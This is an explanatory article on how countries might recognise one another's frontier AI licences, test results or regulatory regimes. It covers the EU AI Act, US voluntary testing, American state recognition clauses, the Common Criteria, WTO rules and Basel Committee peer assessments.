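# Mutual recognition and equivalence decisions between national AI licensing regimes

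## AI licensing in 2026 and the question of foreign licences

Under an artificial intelligence (AI) licensing regime, the law requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before developing or releasing a model. Proposals for such regimes mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Developers usually offer these models in many countries at once, so a country that licenses them will soon have to decide how far to rely on another country's approval of the same model. As of December 2026, no country formally accepts another's licence for a frontier model. Governments have made similar decisions for decades about aircraft, financial firms and personal data, and most of the evidence on how such decisions turn out comes from those fields.

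When a developer wants to offer a model licensed in one country (the home state) in a second country (the accepting state), the second country's regulator has three options. It can repeat the whole review. It then doesn't depend on another regulator, but someone pays for the same tests twice, the developer waits, and the regulator needs specialist staff and a degree of access to the model that few governments have. It can instead accept the foreign licence as it stands, which costs almost nothing but means accepting any mistakes the home regulator made. Or it can accept part of the work. In a hypothetical case, it might accept the home regulator's results on whether the model helps an amateur build a biological weapon, since the answer hardly varies between countries, and test for itself how well the model's safeguards work in its own languages. Aviation authorities call this shorter second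 review validation.

Recognition means that a state treats a foreign licence, test result or system of supervision as meeting some or all of its own requirements. In a mutual recognition agreement, two states each agree to accept specified approvals or test results from the other. A state can also act alone, without the other state having to reciprocate, by issuing an equivalence decision, a finding that the other state's rules and supervision achieve the same results as its own.

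Harmonisation, by contrast, means that states adopt the same rules. It often accompanies recognition, because a regulator finds it easier to trust a review conducted under rules it knows, but neither requires the other. Two countries could require in identical words that a model refuse to help with cyberattacks, and each could still insist on running the tests itself. Conversely, a country that limits who may use a model could accept the licence of a country that relies on safeguards inside the model, provided it was satisfied that both approaches kept the danger equally low. Most AI diplomacy in 2026 aims at common standards, which do not by themselves oblige any country to accept a foreign decision.

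Recognition also requires the foreign country to issue licences. A licence in the strict sense is a permission that the law requires. Some governments have de facto licensing, where no law requires permission but developers wait for official consent before they release a model. The countries that matter most for frontier AI differ on this point.

### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for every provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. Since August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on their models and publish a summary of their training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must also notify the European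 Commission, test the models (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

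The European regime does not license frontier models, either in law or, so far, in practice. A provider notifies the Commission and can then release its model without waiting for approval, although the Commission's power to order a withdrawal gives providers a good reason to talk to it beforehand. The Commission therefore issues no certificate for a frontier model that other countries could accept. They could instead rely on its supervision, because it examines the same model, receives reports of incidents and can impose real sanctions.

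China has de facto licensing for some generative AI services, with a fairly settled procedure. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Chinese administrative law distinguishes a filing, which puts something on record, from a licence, which permits it. In practice, however, officials test the service before they accept the filing, and providers wait for that acceptance before opening the service to the public.

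Foreign regulators would nevertheless find a Chinese filing hard to use, because Chinese officials look for different dangers. The technical standard behind the security assessment lists 31 risks, and the first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values". A European regulator would learn little from a filing about whether a model could help an attacker shut down a power grid, and the Chinese regulator would learn as little from a European evaluation about how the model answers a question on Taiwan. The Measures also do not cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a Chinese model can reach users abroad without any Chinese review.

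### The United States

The United States has no federal licence for frontier models. Instead, developers voluntarily submit models for testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, though CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The government may evaluate their models before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and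 Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, so that testers can see what a model can do without those protections.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets developers ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and choose those partners jointly with the government.

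Section 3(c) of the order bars interpreting these provisions as authority for a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* in Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. Both the May draft and the final order exclude that model.

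The departments finished their work at the beginning of August. The tests measure hacking capabilities, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The report came a few days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The White House official gave no details of the metrics or how the results would be shared. More than a month later, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

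On 29 September, Trump published a further set of commitments, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, submit to independent audits and have a board-level committee review reports on their internal controls. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a mechanism to enforce them and that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

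Binding law exists at the state level. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it does not require them to get permission before releasing a model.

### Does American practice amount to licensing?

The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a sharp critic of the administration, but it bases its case on a public sequence of events. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to block public access to two Anthropic models. The order also cut off users in Europe, as the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*. Two weeks later OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6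 only to a small group of partners, and said it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime but argues that the steps together do. The government determines what standard a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public gets it, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and it does not claim that the June order was wrong on the merits. It objects to the lack of a statute, published rules and judicial review.

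The administration can point to the text of its order, which makes participation voluntary and, in section 3(c), excludes the kind of regime the Center describes. Prohibiting one company from exporting one product also differs legally from requiring all companies to ask permission before they release anything. Trump has since praised the developers' "self-policing". Some observers outside the government accept that the September accord, at least, is voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. Libertarians have little sympathy for licences, so this is some evidence that the accord is voluntary, but the commentary does not consider the secret August framework.

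By the definitions above, the United States has no licence in law. Whether it has a de facto one depends on what happens to a developer that declines to take part. "De facto licensing" is the more accurate description for June and July 2026, because OpenAI changed its launch plan at the government's request and went ahead once the government agreed. But the evidence is only one company that the government stopped and one that held back on request. The Center's case would look much weaker if a developer released a covered model without consulting Washington and suffered no consequences. Outsiders can hardly check this without knowing which releases went through the framework and on what terms.

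The secrecy is a bigger obstacle for an accepting state than the label. A foreign government that wanted to rely on American clearance of a model would find no published standard to compare with its own and no public document recording the decision. It also could not be sure that the tests cover anything besides hacking. The Center wants Congress to write a statute with clear requirements, mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Its argument is domestic, but such a statute would also give other countries something to examine.

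### Calls for mandatory testing and the Manchester Compact

Most of the countries that have asked for mandatory testing import frontier models. On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government released a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. The signatories include the German chancellor, the Canadian prime minister, the president of the Commission and the prime ministers of Norway, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They want companies to test every frontier model before launch and to give qualified external experts enough access to assess its risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can draw on trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to consider a new international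 body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

This is a programme of harmonisation, and the signatories did not agree to accept one another's test results, although common standards and outside assessors would make that much easier. The greater difficulty is that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Mandatory tests in the signatory countries would therefore fall largely on American and Chinese models, whose home governments have promised nothing. American objections go beyond this text. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

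The United Kingdom has no AI licence, in law or in practice. Its AI Security Institute evaluates frontier models with the developers' cooperation. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants an international agreement before dedicated legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out a proposed agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on 30 November in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and will host the group's leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Burnham proposes four guardrails. Humans must be able to tell when an AI system goes wrong and to step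 in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must have grounds for confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

The Compact is a proposal, and as described so far it covers standards but not licences. Burnham's offer to open the AI Security Institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries comes closer to recognition. A government without its own testers might then rely on a British evaluation, which would mean recognising a test result without either country issuing a licence. Nobody has yet announced such an arrangement under the Compact.

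Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the British effort needs both the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. The Greek news site Enikos, in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a report by Politico on 4 December, lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. If the United States stays out, the Compact would mainly unite accepting states, which would still have to decide how to treat models backed only by an unpublished American test.

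## What a state can recognise and by which legal instrument

A government that wants to rely on another country's regulatory work on a frontier model can accept a single test report, every report from a particular testing body, the foreign licence, or the foreign regime as a whole. Each option requires more trust than the one before, because the accepting state relies on more of the foreign authorities' judgement and has fewer chances to check it.

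### From a test report to a whole regime

A state that recognises a test report accepts a finding of fact but still makes its own decision about the model. Suppose the UK's AI Security Institute reports that a model does not help novices with a set of laboratory tasks. A regulator elsewhere could accept that result and compare it with its own threshold. The regulator gives up only control over how the testing was done, but this is a bigger concession for AI models than for electrical plugs because the result depends on how hard the testers tried. Testers who give a model better tools or more attempts, or who use a version without safeguards, will usually find more dangerous abilities. The report also covers only the version tested, and developers change their models often.

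Few governments could check such a report closely. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by a Beijing research institute and a Cambridge academic, reviewed public information on 24 countries. Most had set up institutions to govern AI but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying what developers do. The paper calls for evaluations whose results other countries can compare and review, as an accepting state would need to do before relying on them.

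Recognising a testing body means agreeing in advance to accept what it issues within a defined field. In trade agreements that do this, the foreign laboratory usually tests against the importing country's rules. For example, a Japanese laboratory can test a radio against European requirements, and European authorities then treat its certificate like one from a European laboratory. The accepting state still sets the requirements, but it can no longer review each result before it takes effect. If the laboratory becomes careless or too dependent on a few large clients, the accepting state may find out only after several bad certificates. The 21 governments that called in September 2026 for outside experts to assess frontier models will have to decide whether to recognise each other's experts as soon as two of them approve different ones.

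A licence reflects both the home regulator's findings about test results, safeguards and the developer's security, and its decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. Competent regulators can agree on the findings and still disagree about the decision. For example, one regulator might license a model that slightly raises the risk of a serious cyberattack because it expects large economic benefits, while another refuses. A state that accepts the licence lets a foreign regulator make this trade-off for the state's population, unless the state keeps the power to refuse in individual cases. It also accepts conditions that the home regulator wrote for its own market. For example, a condition that only verified users may reach certain functions does little good in a country where developers have no reliable way to check identities.

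A state that recognises a whole regime accepts every licence issued under it, including future ones. Similarly, once the European Commission decides that a country protects personal data adequately, companies can send data there without asking permission for each transfer. The recognising state also accepts later changes to the foreign regime's rules, budget and staff until it notices and reacts. For frontier AI, it would be trusting another country's regulator to judge models that do not exist yet.

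There is currently no American, British or European AI licence to accept, so a state could recognise only test results and, in the European case, a system of supervision.

### Four legal instruments

A state chooses the legal instrument separately from what it recognises. It could accept a single test report under a treaty, or a whole regime by one minister's decision.

A unilateral decision is the quickest form of recognition because the accepting state needs nobody else's consent. That state can attach conditions, add an expiry clause and withdraw the decision later, so foreign developers cannot rely on it much for long-term plans. The recognition is also one-way, but two governments can make it mutual by each issuing a decision, as the EU and Japan did for personal data in January 2019.

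A bilateral agreement binds both sides. It normally lists the products and testing bodies it covers, sets up a joint committee and fixes a notice period for leaving. These terms take time to negotiate, and regulators may not apply them even after the agreement is signed. The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 with an annex on inspections of medicine factories. Their regulators began to rely on each other's inspections only in November 2017, after the two sides had revised the annex.

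Under a multilateral arrangement, many states adopt one text instead of negotiating in pairs. A legislature can also write recognition into domestic law, setting the conditions in advance. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of China's aviation law, which treats a pilot's licence from any country as valid if that country's requirements are at least as high as the international minimum.

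### The clauses in American state law

California, New York and Illinois have all put recognition clauses into their frontier AI laws. The clauses concern US federal rules, not foreign ones, but they are the most developed provisions of this kind for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that all three follow the same steps.

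Recognition begins when a state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Under California's provision, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the document's rules for reporting serious safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's own, a phrase that is hard to interpret. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require reports to be sent to California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* adds that the federal document must require independent audits comparable to those in Illinois.

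Designation affects a developer only after the developer declares to the state agency that it will use the federal route. The state then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Developers that prefer the state's rules can continue to follow them.

If the company then breaches the federal standard, it violates state law. A developer that has chosen federal guidance in its declaration must therefore follow it under state law, even though federal law doesn't require anyone to. In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident as required faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

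The states therefore use the federal rule but enforce it themselves. The clauses do not oblige a state attorney general to accept a federal agency's finding that a company has complied. A similar clause between countries would recognise another country's requirements but not its regulator's decisions. This would require less trust than accepting a licence, but save the accepting state less work.

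The laws differ in details that would matter to a developer:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Designating federal rules | Optional | Optional | Mandatory |
| State duties that federal compliance can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially the whole Act, including audits |
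| Copies of federal incident reports to the state | Not required | Required at the same time | Not required |
| If the federal rules no longer qualify | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must update its guidance |

California and New York could treat the same federal rule differently because their reporting deadlines differ, a gap that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, also highlights. If Congress required reports within ten days, California could designate the federal rule as stricter than its own, but New York would have trouble calling ten days substantially equivalent to three. The federal duty would then replace a developer's state duty in California but not in New York.

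Illinois law is also less clear about how recognition ends. In California and New York, a company loses its protection when it withdraws its declaration or when the agency revokes the designation. The Illinois law mentions only the company's withdrawal, and requires the agency to issue new guidance if the federal rules no longer qualify. A company could argue that it remains protected in the meantime. An accepting state that adapted the Illinois clause for foreign rules would do better to use California's rule on when protection ends.

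New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing or deploying a frontier model in the state until they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the state does not approve the model, so the requirement is only a little like a licence. New York's clause replaces only the duty to report incidents, so a developer there must still file the statement regardless of federal law. The Illinois clause refers to compliance with the whole Act and leaves open whether it also replaces the duty to file.

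So far there are few federal rules to which these provisions could apply. The White House's voluntary testing framework is unpublished, and its known tests concern hacking, so a state could hardly show that it matches rules on incident reports or audits. The Illinois agency must designate at least one federal document but may find none that qualifies. According to Morrison Foerster, the clauses also serve to give courts less reason to find that a federal law displaces state law by implication, since the state already accepts equivalent federal rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common template that has in effect become a national standard, which also makes a federal equivalent easier to draft. But according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Illinois law is still broader than what the Trump administration seems to want from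 the states, chiefly because it requires audits.

Such a clause would be harder for these states to apply if it covered another country's rules. State officials can use American court decisions to interpret a federal rule and can seek evidence within the country. To enforce a Korean rule against a Korean developer, California would need documents held in Seoul and probably the Korean regulator's help.

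One bill in Illinois did refer to foreign rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which is separate from the law that the state enacted, would protect developers from liability for catastrophic harm that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on its model. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice, or by signing an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models. Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI backed the bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page lists the bill's last action as its return to the Senate's Assignments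 committee on 22 May 2026.

To gain protection from lawsuits under this bill's European option, a developer had only to agree to the European requirements. The bill did not require the Commission, or anyone in Illinois, to find that the developer had met them. The enacted law at least makes a breach of the borrowed standard a violation. Protection from lawsuits is also worth far more to a developer than relief from filing the same report twice.

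### The European route for foreign testing bodies

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows testing bodies from outside the Union to do the work of "notified bodies", the independent organisations that member states appoint to assess certain products before sale. The Union must first conclude an agreement with the body's home country, and the body must either meet the same requirements as a European one, on matters such as independence and competence, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

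The clause combines domestic law with a treaty, and it recognises the testing body but not the foreign country's rules. A Canadian body authorised under Article 39 would examine a product against the AI Act. Canada's own AI rules, if it had any, would be irrelevant. Under Recital 127 of the Act, the Commission should explore international instruments for this purpose and in particular pursue mutual recognition agreements. Recitals explain a law and guide its interpretation, but they do not create duties of their own.

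The EU has mutual recognition agreements for other goods with several countries, including the United States, Japan, Australia and Switzerland. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have concluded one that covers the AI Act, so Article 39 remains unused.

Even with an agreement in place, Article 39 would not help the developer of a frontier model, because it belongs to the Act's chapter on high-risk AI systems. These are systems for particular uses that can seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as medical devices or tools that screen job applicants. Within that chapter, the article covers only systems that need a certificate from a notified body, and many providers may assess their systems themselves.

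General-purpose models fall under a different chapter, which gives notified bodies no role, so there is no European certifier for a foreign body to stand in for. If a hospital supplier built a diagnostic tool on a frontier model, a foreign body could in principle certify the tool under Article 39, but its certificate would not cover whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

The EU could close the gap in two ways. It could amend the Act to require outside assessment of models with systemic risk and extend Article 39 to the assessors. Or the Commission could, within its existing powers, consider a foreign institute's evaluation when deciding whether to investigate a model further. The second would be far easier, but the Commission would be using the evaluation as evidence and would have no obligation to do the same in later cases.

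### The Common Criteria arrangement

The closest working example of multilateral recognition for software comes from computer security. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A manufacturer pays an approved laboratory to evaluate its product. A national certification body, often part of a cybersecurity agency, then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. In 1998 agencies from Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to accept one another's certificates. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement now has around 30 member countries, some of which issue certificates while others only accept them.

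The members recognise certificates, which fall between a test report and a licence. A certificate records that a product met stated security requirements, but not that those requirements are enough for a given purpose. A ministry that buys a certified firewall still has to judge whether the firewall suits its network.

The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly the evaluators examined a product, not how secure it is. At level 2 they study the outline of the design, repeat some of the manufacturer's tests and check whether an attacker with basic skills could break in. At level 4 they also examine source code and assume a somewhat stronger attacker. At level 7 the manufacturer must describe the design in formal, mathematical terms.

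Members used to recognise certificates up to level 4, but in 2014 they revised the arrangement and lowered the general cap to level 2. They still accept evaluations up to level 4 if the laboratory worked from a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements and test activities written by specialists from several countries for one type of product. For a level 5 certificate, other members have to recognise only the part of the evaluation that corresponds to level 2.

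The members wanted results that laboratories in different countries could reproduce, which is harder when an evaluation depends more on the evaluators' skill and judgement. A shared profile leaves less room for judgement, so evaluations that use one are recognised up to a higher level. European agencies had a separate agreement that recognised evaluations up to level 4 in general and up to level 7 for smart cards and similar devices, where they had worked closely together for years. The EU moved this cooperation into its own certification scheme, which began operating in February 2025.

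A member of the arrangement can decline a certificate if recognising it would conflict with the member's own law, particularly if the product is to protect classified information. The participants have also agreed that the text is not legally binding and that they will not try to enforce it in court. The arrangement has lasted more than 25 years on this basis, which suggests that regulators do not always need a treaty.

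A similar arrangement for AI would probably begin with tests that every laboratory runs the same way, such as a fixed set of questions about dangerous chemistry with agreed scoring. To keep results comparable, it would exclude or cap tests in which specialists spend weeks trying to get round a model's safeguards, though these are often more informative for a frontier model. Each state would then have to repeat some of the most expensive work itself, at least until experts had written the equivalent of a collaborative profile. Writing one takes time, and a profile for this year's models might fit next year's badly.

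### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager and colleagues propose recognising whole regimes. They want states to create an International AI Organization that certifies jurisdictions, not companies or models. It would check whether a country has put agreed minimum standards into law and whether its authorities can enforce them. The model for the second check is the Financial Action Task Force, the international anti-money-laundering body, which assesses countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as their statutes.

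The standards could require each country to issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train and deploy models above a computing threshold (the proposal's example is 10^24 operations). Companies that train such models would also need a company licence, which would depend on their security and past compliance. Operators of large data centres would need a third, and could not provide computing power to unlicensed companies or projects. The computing threshold was expected to change over time, and New York's law already uses one a hundred times higher, at 10^26 operations.

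National regulators would supervise the companies. This would protect commercial and military secrets, since international staff would not normally need to see the inner workings of an American or Chinese model. A country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but it would still have to impose any penalties itself.

Trade restrictions would give the certificates force. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. In a stronger version, a state would have to adopt these restrictions to be certified. International agreements often suffer because each member hopes another will punish violators. Under the stronger version, punishment would be the default, and states would have to cooperate to avoid it. This version would be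 harder to launch, and the departure of one large market could set off further departures.

The paper's case rests mainly on precedents. Ships from countries that fall short of international maritime standards can face costly inspections or lose access to foreign ports. The share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, to 23 in 2019, despite vastly more passengers. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because aircraft became safer for many reasons besides international audits, and a country can adopt rules against money laundering without reducing it, a difficulty the paper notes. A study the paper cites is more persuasive. It found that treaties with enforcement through trade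 or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

A central certifier would simplify the diplomacy. If each pair among *n* states needs its own agreement, the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so ten states need 45 bilateral agreements. They would need 90 one-way decisions, because each state would have to assess nine others. With a central certifier, they would need only ten certifications. An eleventh state would add ten bilateral agreements but only one certification. The 21 countries that signed the September call for mandatory testing would need 210 bilateral agreements or 21 certifications, although EU members would probably negotiate as one.

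The number of decisions does not measure the effort they take. A certifier has to persuade all its members to accept one standard and one judgement about each country, whereas two states can agree on whatever suits them both. Each participant must still pass a law giving the certificates effect.

The bigger problem is the trade sanction. Software crosses borders without passing through customs, and the paper concedes that controls would have to develop further. Since 2023, companies in almost every industry have also started to use AI in design, programming and administration. If the United States or China stayed outside, a ban on goods with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chain would now affect a large part of world trade, and few governments could credibly threaten that. A narrower ban on offering uncertified frontier models and services would be more credible, but it would put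 less pressure on a country with a large home market.

The paper also assumed that the leading AI countries would develop licensing or something close to it. The American order of June 2026 rules out a mandatory licence under its provisions, so a certifier that required one would have to refuse the United States, which has the most important developers. The paper also considers a club of like-minded states, which could start sooner and share information more freely but would have less legitimacy elsewhere. For now, a club looks like the more realistic way to begin.

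### Limits under World Trade Organization rules

A state that accepts one country's approvals but refuses another's treats developers from the two countries differently. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit how far members may do this, but the limits depend on whether an AI model counts as a good or a service.

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) applies to goods. Under Article 2.7, members must give "positive consideration" to accepting other members' technical regulations as equivalent, even if these differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that the foreign rules adequately fulfil the same objectives. Under Article 6, members must accept test results and certificates from other members whenever possible, provided that the foreign procedures give the same assurance as their own. They may first consult about the competence of the foreign bodies, and may limit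 acceptance to those the exporting government has designated. Article 6 also encourages mutual recognition agreements but does not require them.

These duties leave a regulator wide discretion, because the accepting state must be satisfied. A refusal is harder to defend when the regulator has accepted a very similar foreign procedure, because other provisions of the agreement prohibit discrimination between like products from different members.

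For services, Article VII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) allows a member to recognise licences or certificates from a particular country, either by agreement or on its own initiative. If it uses an agreement, it must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to join that agreement or negotiate a comparable one. If it acts alone, it must let any other member show that its licences deserve the same treatment. In both cases, it may not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised restriction on trade. If Canada unilaterally accepted British AI licences, for instance, it would have to hear South Korea's case for equal treatment, but it could still reject the Korean licences on their merits.

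A model inside an imported robot is part of a good, and the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) would probably govern the rules on it. A subscription to a model that users reach over the internet looks like a service. Downloaded model weights are harder to classify, because WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about whether digital products sent electronically across borders are goods, services or something else. Recital 127 of the AI Act refers to the EU's commitments under TBT, so the EU treats at least the assessment of high-risk systems as product regulation, even though providers can deliver many of those systems online.

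Article VII of GATS may not cover frontier AI licences, because it deals with the licensing of service suppliers and a frontier AI licence might apply to the model instead of the company. If a panel read the article narrowly, the accepting state could not rely on its permission to recognise selectively, but would still have a general duty to treat like services from all members equally. It would then have to argue that a model from a country with weak supervision is not "like" one from a country with strong supervision.

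Trager and colleagues consider trade restrictions on AI compatible with WTO law in principle. Members may take measures necessary to protect life or health if these do not discriminate arbitrarily, and may protect their essential security interests. Trager and colleagues are probably right about a ban on a model that has failed a safety test. The case is less clear for a ban on furniture whose designer used AI from an uncertified country, since the furniture itself is harmless. They say that such exceptions usually concern the final product and only arguably the way it is made. Restrictions can be reviewed even when a state invokes security. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could examine whether the conditions for the security exception were present.

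WTO enforcement is weak because the Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing, unless both sides have joined the interim arrangement that some WTO members use instead. An accepting state can still reduce its legal risk with little effort by publishing its recognition criteria, using them for allies and rivals alike, and letting any country apply.

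## How a foreign regulator's competence is examined

Two countries can pass the same law on frontier models and apply it very differently. For example, both might forbid releasing any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. One country might have thirty specialists spend a month testing a version of the model that has no safeguards, while the other has two officials read the developer's own report. Both regulators might then issue a licence in the same words, but an accepting state could learn much about the model only from the first.

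Foreign regulators differ mostly in whether they have staff who can design and run tests, and enough access to the model to run them properly. The accepting state also needs to know that the foreign regulator is independent of the developer, and of ministers who want the developer to succeed, and that it would actually refuse a licence. The wording of a statute can't establish any of this. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, which two countries could achieve even if one of them had nobody able to run a test.

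A regulator with stronger legal powers can have less practical experience. By March 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had evaluated 16 models but had no enforcement powers, according to *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission's AI Office, which was to supervise general-purpose models under a binding law, had not carried out a technical evaluation and was still looking for its lead scientific adviser.

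### The Basel Committee's grades for bank rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members come from 28 jurisdictions, sets minimum standards for internationally active banks, such as how much capital they must hold to absorb losses. Since 2012 its members have assessed one another's rules against these standards. The assessments give all members a common judgement of each member's rules, but do not oblige anyone to admit a foreign bank.

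The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes how the Committee assesses a jurisdiction's banking rules against its standards. The jurisdiction first assesses itself and submits its legal texts and data from a sample of banks that normally hold at least 60 per cent of the relevant assets. Experts from other members then compare the domestic rules with the standard line by line, with two assessors on each part. They discuss apparent gaps with the authorities and may meet banks without officials present. A separate team reviews the draft, and the full Committee approves it by consensus, with any dissent recorded in a footnote. The process takes about a year.

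The assessors look for differences in substance, not wording, and estimate how much each one matters. Where they can, they calculate a difference's effect on the ratios that the sample banks report, and otherwise they use their judgement. They also count differences that could become important within three years. Only binding, public instruments that courts would generally uphold qualify as rules, so the unpublished American framework for testing AI models would not.

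The overall grade depends on the combined effect of the gaps on financial stability and fair competition. A jurisdiction is "compliant" if they have none, "largely compliant" if the effect is limited, "partially non-compliant" if it is significant and "non-compliant" if it is severe. Until 2025 the Committee called the third grade "materially non-compliant". The overall grade should normally be no more than one step better than the worst grade for any component.

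In December 2014 the Committee published its assessments of the EU and the US, which cover the rules on risk-based capital:

| Grade in 2014 | EU components | US components |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **Materially non-compliant** | **Largely compliant** |

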